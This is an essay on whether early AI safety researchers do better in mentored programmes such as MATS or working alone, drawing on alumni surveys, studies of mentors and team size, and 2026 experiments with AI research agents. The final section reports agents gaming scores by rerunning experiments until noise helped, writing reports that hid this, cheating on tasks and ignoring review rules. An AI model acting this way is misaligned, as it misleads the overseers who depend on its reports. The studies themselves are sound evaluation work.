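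Other programmes are about as selective. Larkin cites a May 2026 guide that gives admission rates of 3–10% for the selective full-time programmes and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, which would be a little over 30 people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years and that getting in is nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

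Applying to several programmes helps less than one might hope. Someone with a 5% chance at each of four programmes would have a 19% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. But the programmes all look for similar skills, so an applicant rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others, which makes the chance of at least one offer lower than 19%.

The LTFF was much easier to get money from during its busiest period. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it accepted 37% of applications, or 50% excluding those it rejected without a full evaluation. These figures include organisations and people who had received grants before, so an unknown beginner's chances were probably lower. Even so, grantees were almost certainly a less select group than today's MATS fellows. If they also produced less, that difference in selection could be the entire reason.

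### What MATS alumni do afterwards

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one was working on AI capabilities, though two more people who replied after the main analysis were too.

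More than half of the roughly 157 alumni didn't reply to the survey. The 78% of respondents who were working on alignment come to about 56 people. That would be 36% of all alumni if none of the non-respondents were still in the field, and 90% if all of them were. The real figure is probably somewhere in the middle, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

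The 29% had a mentor first and then worked alone, so mentored programmes and independent research aren't always rival routes. Gleave would recommend that order, though their mentorship was much shorter than a PhD. MATS doesn't report how many of them wanted to be independent. One had about ten project ideas to pursue alone, starting with the quick ones. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they had met at MATS had made a world of difference. A third had applied for AI safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful.

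The two groups also overlapped before the programme. When MATS asked the 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might otherwise have done, allowing more than one answer, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment. MATS may therefore have replaced a period of working alone for about a quarter of this cohort, and those participants' later careers would be the most useful to follow.

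In the alumni survey, 68% of respondents had published some alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly a LessWrong post. Of those who answered a question about their publication, 78% said it would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme. That figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and alumni tend to be generous to a programme that paid and housed them. Just 8% thought MATS had made the publication much better.

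Of the alumni, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. The mentors who helped least generally had very little time or little experience of mentoring. If these ratings are right, a lone researcher could get much of the benefit of a programme by working in an office with other beginners, even without a senior supervisor. But the peers at MATS had all passed its selection process, and a beginner may not be able to assemble an equally good group.

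Several alumni had started research organisations, though MATS gives no total. One said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wouldn't exist without the programme. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, had also received $30,103 from the LTFF in February 2022 for AI safety research. It is reasonable to give both the grant and the programme some credit for Apollo, so an adviser could cite it as a success for either route.

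A few people felt MATS had set them back. One thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job with harder technical problems. Another found that a research proposal and a five-minute talk took a lot of time away from research. A third left feeling they had no place in the AI safety community and lost some of their interest in it, although they wondered if this was a useful thing to learn.

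### The later survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It has published results for the 106 respondents from its fourth and later cohorts, but gives no response rate. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to reply, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

The employment figures need even more caution. In MATS's table, between 83% and 100% of each cohort's respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and between 50% and 100% at a leading AI company. Someone on a company's safety team might count as both, which would explain some of the overlap. But MATS's written summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The results don't show how many people were working independently, so the 29% from 2024 is more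 useful for this debate.

The publication figures mainly reflect how long research takes. About 79% of respondents from the fourth to sixth cohorts had published something since MATS, compared with 36% from the eighth, who had only recently finished. MATS counted blank answers as "no". A six-month grant would probably show similarly poor results if judged the week it ended, whether or not the grantee had a mentor.

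When MATS asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skills. The last three answers together did receive more mentions than skills, but skills were the most common single answer. References and connections are harder for a lone researcher to replace than skills, which can be learned from a published curriculum and a lot of practice.

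### Other programmes

Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, says in *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* that about 70% of recent fellows went on to a fully funded extension of up to six months. This is encouraging for anyone worried about having no income after nine weeks. But as a measure of success, it has the same weakness as MATS's extension rate, because a programme with more money can extend more people without their research being any better.

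AI Safety Camp takes people with less experience than MATS does. One critic found that a list of its publications included two papers from projects since 2022, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. The organisers answered that they don't push teams towards selective journals or conferences. They want people on the edge of the field to learn by doing and find out whether the work suits them. By that standard, finding out in three months that you dislike research is a good result, though it would count as a failure in almost any outcome survey.

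These differences make it misleading to rank programmes by what their alumni publish. A grid in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by how ready applicants should be, and places MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program in the most advanced group. An AI model helped make the grid, and its author acknowledges that the placements are debatable. Even so, AI Safety Camp could help its participants more than MATS does but produce fewer papers.

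The organisers of one introductory AI safety course looked more carefully at whether the course had caused its alumni's outcomes. They estimated that 123 of 342 alumni, or 36%, were working roughly full-time on AI safety, but 18 of them had been doing so before the course began. Of the remaining 105, 85 had already wanted to work in the field, so the course may have helped them get there sooner or made no difference. The other 20, about 6% of all alumni, are the easiest to credit to the course. They had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and the organisers believe that most of them wouldn't be in the field without it. This was a course rather than a research programme, but the 78% figure for MATS respondents might fall similarly if someone asked the same questions about them.

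The independent dataset in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* may eventually help. It covers the careers of more than 600 alumni from several fellowships, over 200 of them from MATS. Because it doesn't depend on who answers a survey, it should include more of the people who left. Its author lists questions others could use it to answer, including how many alumni are still in AI safety one, two or three years later and which fellowships lead to independent research. Anyone who tries will first have to decide what counts as working in AI safety. One person who estimated retention across fellowships admitted to judging by eye, without a formal definition.

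### Whether mentored projects cluster

If Wentworth's argument for starting alone is right, people who learn from established researchers will mostly work on established subjects. The way MATS chooses people supports this. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written from inside MATS, says the programme selects people to fit its existing mentors and is far from ideal for training researchers who connect theory with experiments and sometimes start new paradigms. Such people are rare, take years to develop and have few jobs open to them, but can have an outsized effect on the field. The essay estimated that they needed 12 to 24 months, at a time when MATS offered ten weeks and an optional four-month extension. MATS has since lengthened the extension and added the residency, which comes close to meeting that need, at least for people who already have an agenda.

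Mentored work leans towards experiments. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that over 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do experimental work, and says most fellowship teams do too. Programmes may be preparing people for the jobs that exist. But if the field most needs new ideas in theory, as Wentworth believes, programmes are sending few people to work on it.

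Transformer makes the broader complaint that AI safety research is concentrated in a few small clusters, with mechanistic interpretability as its main example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in that area misguided and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of related grantmakers. Academics who study language models have similarly criticised the field's trainees, who they say keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. Both a trainee who copies a mentor's habits and a lone beginner who reads only LessWrong would make this mistake.

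For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published in December 2026, Garg collected the projects and mentors that MATS, SPAR (a part-time, remote mentoring programme), Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly, and labelled each by research theme. Garg had already read many project descriptions during several months of applying for short research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success. Garg sees each project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next generation should learn.

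Labels like these are a good way to measure which subjects mentors offer. Testing Wentworth's prediction would also require labelling the projects of people working alone, who may follow fashion just as closely. The LTFF's individual grants in 2022 and early 2023 included several for interpretability, including Bloom's and part of Turner's. A project's theme is also a crude guide to its originality. Two people can both work on interpretability and disagree about what it would mean to understand a model, while someone with an unusual topic may be restating an old idea.

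The evidence so far suggests that programmes steer people towards their mentors' subjects. It doesn't show that the same people would have chosen more original subjects if they had worked alone. Refine gave its participants the freedom to choose such subjects, and none of them left with a radically new agenda.

### The selection effect

In the outcome records, 78% of MATS respondents were working on alignment and 48% of LTFF grants went at least as well as expected, but these figures don't show that mentoring works better. The MATS figure includes anyone still working in the field, even if they have produced nothing useful, while the LTFF figure can include excellent grants whose recipients then moved to another field. Even if both programmes used the same measure, the comparison would still be subject to a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes from who took a path rather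 than from the path itself.

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply to a programme with 100 places. Strong applicants, of whom there are 200, have a 60% chance of getting a research job within two years, and the other 800 have a 10% chance. The programme doesn't change anyone's chances, but its staff are good at spotting talent and admit 80 strong applicants and 20 others.

| | Strong applicants | Other applicants | Research jobs after two years | Share with a job |
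|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50% |
| Rejected | 120 | 780 | 150 | 17% |

Suppose that people who got into a programme are three times as likely as rejected applicants to find a research job, although the programme did nothing for them. The organisers survey all 100 alumni, half of whom have research jobs. If 70% of those with research jobs reply but only 30% of the rest do, the organisers receive 50 replies, 35 of them from people with research jobs. They can then truthfully report that 70% of respondents have research jobs, although the figure for all alumni is 50%. The survey's response rate is also 50%, slightly higher than MATS achieved in 2024.

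Real programmes probably do help, but the example shows that a large gap in outcomes can appear without any help. The size of the gap also changes when the applicants change, even if the teaching stays the same. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* warns that shifts in who applies partly explain changes in MATS mentors' evaluations and in publications.

Selection affects independent researchers less predictably. Some work alone because every programme rejected them, which makes the group look worse. Others, like Wentworth, have an unusual agenda and enough skill to attract funding for it, which makes the group look better. The group's average is therefore a poor guide to how either kind of researcher will do.

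MATS and the LTFF also evaluate their own work. Both depend on donors who want to see results, and both chose which questions to ask. They have been fairly open about this. MATS published its alumni's complaints and corrected an error in its count of people working on capabilities, and the LTFF hoped to bring in outside evaluators. Sempere had no stake in the fund's success, but he had less information than its managers did.

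### A fairer comparison

Mentors already rank MATS applicants in the final stage, so MATS could run a better test by comparing people who narrowly received an offer with people who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in ability, especially if senior researchers agree as little about applicants as they do about proposals. The test would be better still if MATS chose by lottery among applicants when a mentor couldn't rank one above another.

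The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose that 50% of those who narrowly got in were doing alignment research two years later, compared with 35% of those who narrowly missed. A study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. MATS makes only about 120 offers per cohort, mostly to people who aren't near the cutoff, so a study of MATS would have to combine several cohorts and wait two years after the last one.

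Even then, the study would measure the effect of an offer from MATS. Some of the people who narrowly missed an offer would join another programme, some would find a job and some would work alone. To learn about working alone, someone would have to ask each of them what they did next, before anyone knew how that had turned out.

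## Studies of teams, mentors and independence in other sciences

MATS and the LTFF have records of hundreds of people, most of whom entered the field only a few years ago. Researchers who study science itself can follow tens of thousands of careers for decades, so they can compare scientists who looked alike at the start. But nobody has assigned students to mentors at random, so selection effects remain a problem in all these studies.

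### Small teams and original work

The best-known evidence that small groups are more original comes from *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), which appeared in *Nature* in 2019. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects and found that small teams tended to disrupt earlier work, while large teams tended to develop it.

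A paper is disruptive in this sense if later researchers cite it and ignore the work it was built on. It is developmental if they cite it together with that work. The disruption index turns this into a number between −1 and 1:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

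In a simple example, an old paper, P, is the only reference in a newer paper, Q. Of three later papers, the first cites only Q, the second cites both Q and P, and the third cites only P. F, B and R are each 1, so D = (1 − 1)/3 = 0, which puts Q halfway between disrupting and developing. If the second paper had not cited P, Q's score would be (2 − 0)/3, or about 0.67. If the first had also cited P, it would be (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67.

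As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. A solo author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Solo authors and small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other people took longer to notice what they had done.

Wu and colleagues checked whether the effect arises because small teams choose different subjects. They compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, accounting for each paper's topic, and nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. This fits Wentworth's view that people think differently when they aren't working within a group's framing, though a scientist might also save their strangest ideas for projects with few co-authors.

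The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, but not in computer science or engineering, the fields closest to most alignment research. The data on papers covered only journals, and computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, so the exception may not mean much. A result about funding is more worrying for anyone who lives on grants. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from large government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may expect this and write them, or teams may feel bound by the plan they were funded to carry out. An independent alignment researcher with a six-month grant could face all three problems.

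### The dispute over the index

Critics think the index partly measures the length of a paper's reference list. Suppose Q had cited a second old paper, and the first of the three later papers had cited it too. F would fall to 0, B would rise to 2, and Q's score would drop from 0 to −0.67, although Q influenced the same people. A longer list also brings in more papers that cite one of the references but not Q, which increases R and moves the score towards zero.

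*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that longer reference lists reduce disruption scores. Its evidence comes from simulations, regressions and a comparison of articles in the journal PNAS with articles in PNAS Plus, which differed only in length.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, applied the criticism to team size. Using about 47 million papers, they reproduced the original pattern and found that larger teams cite more references. When they randomly deleted references from the larger teams' papers until the lists were about as short as those of solo authors, the pattern reversed and larger teams scored higher.

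They also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one of its references at a time and averages the results. By this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested each index on six lists of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize winners, by checking how often it ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one. The new index did so 94–98% of the time, depending on the list, compared with 26–79% for the original.

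Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), objecting that almost every important paper counts as disruptive under the new index. In 1995, one group of physicists made a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from rubidium atoms. Soon afterwards, a second group made a condensate more than a hundred times larger from sodium. The second group's paper extended the first group's discovery, and it scores −0.55 on the original index but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

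This happens because the new index gives obscure references as much weight as famous ones. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, at most 100 later papers can cite both. The paper's score against that reference is therefore at least (1,000 − 200)/1,000 = 0.8, however closely the two are related. Most reference lists contain many obscure papers, so the average score is high.

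Both criticisms seem right to some extent. Lin and colleagues deny that the original index depends systematically on reference length. They also found that, among papers with equal numbers of references, larger teams still wrote more of the most developmental 5%. But a defender of independent research needs to know whether small teams write more of the most disruptive papers, which this comparison doesn't address.

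In an earlier paper, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) reported that disruption still fell as team size grew after they accounted for reference length, citations and historical period. They added that small teams' contributions take a decade or more to show, and that measuring after only five years can make large teams look more disruptive. Huang and Xie didn't see this reversal in papers published before 1990, for which the original index favoured small teams even after two years.

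Missing data also distort the scores. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R are both zero. Holst and colleagues argued that such papers explain an apparent decline in disruptive science. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), who had reported the decline, replied that the decline remains when they use the critics' data and exclude those papers.

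Researchers who have studied team size for years disagree about whether its effect is positive or negative. For now, it would be unwise to start alone just because small teams are supposed to be more original.

### Lone inventors

The disruption index also doesn't measure whether an original idea is good. A paper cited only once scores 1, the maximum, if nobody cites its references. In Wu and colleagues' study, 69% of the software projects had the maximum score.

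In a study of patents, *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, Singh and Fleming (2010) proposed that collaboration leads to fewer very poor inventions, because colleagues reject more of the bad ideas, and to more breakthroughs, because colleagues bring more ideas to combine. If this is right, a lone inventor runs a higher risk of failure without the better chance of a breakthrough that one might expect from working alone.

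Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, describe earlier research as consistently finding that lone inventors do significantly worse than teams at producing breakthroughs, but they challenge the conclusion that teamwork is better. One reason for caution is that promising ideas attract collaborators, so some inventors work alone because their ideas were too weak to interest anyone else.

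Someone working alone can get part of the benefit of working with others without much effort, by showing a plan to three people who will criticize it before starting. This should remove some bad ideas, as Gleave expects a mentor to do. It's harder to replace the ideas that come up when people with different backgrounds work on the same problem every day.

### Early contact with leading scientists

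Li, Aste and colleagues (2019), in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, studied 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They checked whether each had written a paper with a top scientist within three years of first publishing. They defined a top scientist as someone among the 5% most cited authors in the discipline that year.

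Early on, most of the researchers were outside the top 10% for number of papers, citations and the prestige of their institution. In this group, 27.2% of those with a top co-author had become top scientists by the twentieth year of their careers, compared with 15.7% of the rest. Among people in the top 10% on all three measures, a top co-author made no difference, and more than 75% became top scientists either way.

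Li and colleagues also matched researchers who had a top co-author with researchers who had similar early records but no top co-author. Over 20 years, those with a top co-author received between 18% and 37% more citations, depending on the field. But matching can't account for abilities that don't yet appear in a publication record. A senior scientist who has worked with two students, each with three papers, may know which one is better and may write papers only with that one. The sample also contains only people who published for at least 20 years, so it can't show whether a top co-author helps anyone stay in science.

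Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to control for good students choosing good mentors. Their data cover 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors who looked the same on 11 measures, including citations, papers, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students who arrived before the prize couldn't have known about it, so the mentors in each group should have attracted students of about the same quality.

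The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves, or 2.1 times as likely after Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the students and their mentors. The adjusted figure may be too low, because the adjustments covered factors such as the student's own citations and co-authors, which a good mentor might well have improved. It could also be too high, because bright students can sometimes recognise an exceptional scientist before any prize committee does, and choose to work with them. However, the two groups of students got equally good first jobs, which is some evidence that they were equally able to begin with.

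For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students published less than the other students and averaged fewer citations, 28 a year against 37. After that, they pulled ahead. Judging the mentors by their students' records after five years would therefore have favored those whose students did worse in the long run.

This is a problem for surveys of mentored programmes, which usually check on people within two or three years, and for beginners who expect AI to take over much of the research within five years. Such a beginner might reasonably choose the mentor whose students do well early, even if another mentor's students would do better in the end.

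### How far to move from a mentor's topics

Ma and colleagues found that students did best when they studied different topics from their mentor and wrote few papers with them. In their model, the log odds of winning a prize are 1.5 lower for a student who writes every paper with the mentor than for one who writes none with the mentor, which makes the odds 78% lower (e^−1.5 ≈ 0.22). If the relationship is linear, writing a fifth of one's papers with the mentor corresponds to odds about 26% lower.

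The finding gives some support to Wentworth's worry about inherited framings, but none to skipping supervision, because every student in that study had a mentor. According to Kellogg Insight, a magazine from his business school, Uzzi advises students to learn their mentor's tacit knowledge, the kind that is hard to write down, and use it to break new ground.

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, found that students' lifetime citations rose with the distance between their topics and their mentors' up to a point, then fell. They used about half a million mentoring records from chemistry, neuroscience and physics. To measure distance, they linked papers that later authors had cited together and counted the links between the student's work and the mentor's. They found the same result when they compared the text of the papers instead.

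Students who eventually overtook their mentors often began with one of the mentor's side interests and later moved into subjects the mentor had never worked on. Xing and colleagues found that continuing to publish with the mentor after the first five years was associated with fewer citations in chemistry and neuroscience, while sharing collaborators with the mentor was associated with more citations in all three fields studied. Keeping the mentor's contacts while moving away from the mentor's main subject seems to help.

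The analysis of distance and collaboration covers people with careers of at least 30 years. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't count students who tried to become independent early and then left academia. If there were many such students, moving far from the mentor is riskier than the curve suggests. The full model also explains only 16–20% of the variation in citations, so individual results can differ a lot from the overall pattern.

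New biomedical faculty, by contrast, did better when their research stayed closer to their adviser's. Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, followed 11,289 of them in the United States through their first ten years of running their own research. Those who stayed closer won more R01 grants (a major type of grant from the National Institutes of Health), published more and received more citations. Their work was no less disruptive than that of faculty who had moved further away.

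Ding and colleagues think the main reason is tacit knowledge, which is easier to pick up from an adviser who works on the same questions. The adviser's reputation seemed to matter less.

Timing may help explain the difference between these results and those of Ma and colleagues. Ding and colleagues studied scientists' first decade running a lab, when funders want evidence that they can do what they propose. A major prize often rewards work that took longer and that people associate with the winner alone. The two studies also measured different things, since a scientist can stay on an adviser's subject without writing papers with the adviser. A beginner could reasonably stay fairly close to an adviser at first and move away later, although neither study tested that sequence.

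Having more than one mentor may also help. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists, mostly in mathematics and nearby parts of physics and chemistry. They measured success by how many doctoral students a person later supervised. People who had several supervisors did better than those who had one. Those whose supervisors came from very different areas were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none. This measure suits alignment poorly, because many good alignment researchers never supervise a PhD, but the finding fits Gleave's advice to learn how a wide range of researchers judge ideas.

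### Leaving the adviser after a PhD

Soon after Ariel Rosenfeld got a tenure-track job in computer science, his head of department reprimanded him for still publishing with his doctoral adviser. He was surprised, and could find no research to support the warning. He and Maksimov then tested it in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022).

One study grouped 3,401 computer scientists by whether, and how quickly, they stopped writing papers with their adviser after their PhD. Some stopped almost at once, some stopped gradually over about five years, and some carried on. The table shows the average number of citations in each group, with the number of people in brackets.

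| After the PhD, joint papers with the adviser | Citations after 5 years | Citations after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost at once | 2,311 (1,950) | 4,520 (599) |
| Stopped over about five years | 1,924 (1,155) | 3,682 (364) |
| Continued | 1,622 (296) | 2,541 (30) |

Rosenfeld and Maksimov conclude that young computer scientists should stop collaborating with their advisers, and the sooner the better. They argue that people who stopped at once and people who stopped gradually were similarly promising, because their advisers had similar records. They don't extend this argument to people who kept collaborating. That group had more successful advisers and had published about as many papers during the PhD as those who stopped at once.

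But the people who stopped writing with their adviser at once were already more independent as students. They had written 49% of their papers with their adviser, compared with 69% for those who continued. Perhaps breaking away early made them successful, or perhaps people who can run their own projects do well and also need an adviser less. Someone in the group that continued can't become like those who stopped just by refusing to write papers with their adviser.

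The study also leaves out everyone who stopped publishing within five years. If we count those people as having no citations, the advantage of immediately ending work with an adviser would disappear if people who continued that work were about 1.4 times as likely to keep publishing for five years (2,311/1,622 ≈ 1.4). Nobody knows whether they were. Among people who did publish for that long, those who continued with their adviser had careers about 10% shorter, which suggests that they were not.

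Joint papers are an imperfect sign of dependence. A graduate who stops writing papers with an adviser but still phones the adviser every week counts as fully independent in the database, even though they have the arrangement that Gleave recommends.

### Applying these results to alignment

Even the researchers who became independent early in these studies did so late by the standards of alignment. Rosenfeld and Maksimov's computer scientists had finished a PhD, which typically took four years. Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 articles. By the time these people set their own agendas, they knew how to design an experiment and had seen other researchers abandon bad ideas. A 22-year-old who starts alone on a grant lacks this knowledge and experience and has never had a mentor, so findings about when to leave one don't apply.

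A small team is also very different from a lone beginner. The solo author of a physics paper may be a professor who has spent years discussing the idea with colleagues, and a team of three may include two senior scientists. If small teams are more original, that would be a good argument for joining a three-person research group, but a much weaker one for working alone at home.

Citations are a poor measure of alignment research because the field is young and publishes much of its work informally. Wentworth and Byrnes put many of their ideas on forums, which a database of journal articles doesn't cover. Citations in a small field also depend on which topics are popular. A competent paper on a popular interpretability method will probably get more citations than a better paper on a problem that 20 people care about. Those neglected problems are the ones that advocates of independence most want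 people to choose.

The disruption index would work especially badly for the research that Wentworth recommends. Suppose an independent researcher writes a paper that takes an idea from statistical mechanics and cites only one source, a classic physics paper with 10,000 citations. Fifty alignment researchers then cite the new paper, and none of them cites the classic. Within alignment, the new paper has completely replaced its source. Its score is still 50/(50 + 10,000), or about 0.005, because thousands of physicists went on citing the classic without citing the new paper. The new index gives the same score because the paper has only one reference.

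The findings about mentors probably apply to alignment research better than those about team size. People in any field have to learn which experiments to trust and when to give up on an idea, and much of that is hard to write down. Uzzi thinks people pass on such knowledge best face to face, which would be a reason to prefer an in-person programme to a remote one. Ma and colleagues also found that students did less well when their mentor had many students. MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, so its fellows should mostly avoid this problem.

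Choosing a mentor is harder in alignment than in chemistry, where a student can look up an adviser's papers from the past 20 years and find out what became of earlier students. Few alignment mentors have supervised long enough to have such a record, and a short one may mislead, since the future prizewinners' students looked worse than their peers for a decade. An applicant can at least ask former mentees what they learned and whether they ever pursued a question of their own. It may also be worth asking which problems the mentor finds interesting but has no time for, since Xing and colleagues found that students who overtook their mentors often started on the mentor's side interests.

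## Experiments on AI as a substitute for colleagues and mentors

A team gives a beginner help running experiments and advice on which ones are worth running. The scientists in the studies of mentors and teams built their careers before AI could provide either, so their records can't show how much a lone researcher misses today. In 2026, several groups measured how well AI systems carry out and judge research.

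### Running experiments

The best results for someone working alone come from alignment problems where progress can already be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The agents proposed and tested ways to train small open models further, trying to improve the safety scores without making the models less capable. They found fixes for all ten failures. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not been optimising for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

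The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The agents tested and revised their methods many times, which a lone researcher can now pay to have done. This repeated testing probably explains part of the agents' lead, and their first ideas may have been no better than the humans'.

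Using AI agents for research is fairly cheap. In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The final method did almost as well as training on the correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000 for 800 hours of agents' work, or $22 an hour, including the cost of training models. At that price, the $10,000 a year that Bloom once budgeted for computing would pay for about 450 hours.

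### Questions without a score

AI agents do much worse at research without a numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and asked each paper's authors to grade what it produced. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

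According to the team's account in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to get their work reviewed. This closely resembles the shrinking project in Hobbhahn's typical grant, except that it took a day instead of several months. However, two papers are a very small sample.

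In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, adjusted for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

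Both models wrote reports suggesting they had succeeded. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still didn't match it.

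A lone researcher who uses agents therefore has to check the agents' work, which is hard even for professionals. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, where a single run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, all full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated to raise a score, and sometimes raised it honestly but missed the point of the task. The latest models still need this kind of checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

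### Choosing the next experiment

A mentor also helps a beginner decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models do this, separately from how well they code. One model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code and carries out the experiments. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

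Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same conditions and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They took the best expert attempt on each task as the standard and divided the computing time that expert needed to reach a given score by the time a model needed. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's ratio is 2.

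The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it would typically need about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay. For this kind of decision, a beginner with a few hundred dollars can probably get better advice than most mentors could give.

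However, the conditions were unusually favourable, because a reliable score usually came back within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and how they calculated it on four of the tasks, an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts used for comparison could still see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would do against experts who couldn't.

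The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Defenders of the PhD say that self-taught researchers often skip this step too, so a beginner may not notice when an AI model skips it.

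Gleave values mentors partly because they can often tell how promising an idea is without testing it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a similar skill in models by asking them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of the experiments and the results of earlier ones. The best models' predictions are now about halfway between a naive guess that the score won't change and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will be 90% of the way to that limit by October 2030.

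### Choosing the question

*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste in AI models, separates strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). Jaffe and Sherburn say they measured only how well models design and interpret experiments. They left out choosing problems worth solving, which they describe as a significant part of taste.

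The two skills differ because a set task comes with a measure of success. At the company whose prompt injection tests no longer predict attacks in real use, an agent could try dozens of ways to improve the model's test score and quickly learn which worked best. But those results wouldn't show that the test had become useless. Someone would have to ask what the score is for, and might then wait months or years to find out whether the replacement question was better. The answer also depends on what other people are working on and how future AI systems turn out.

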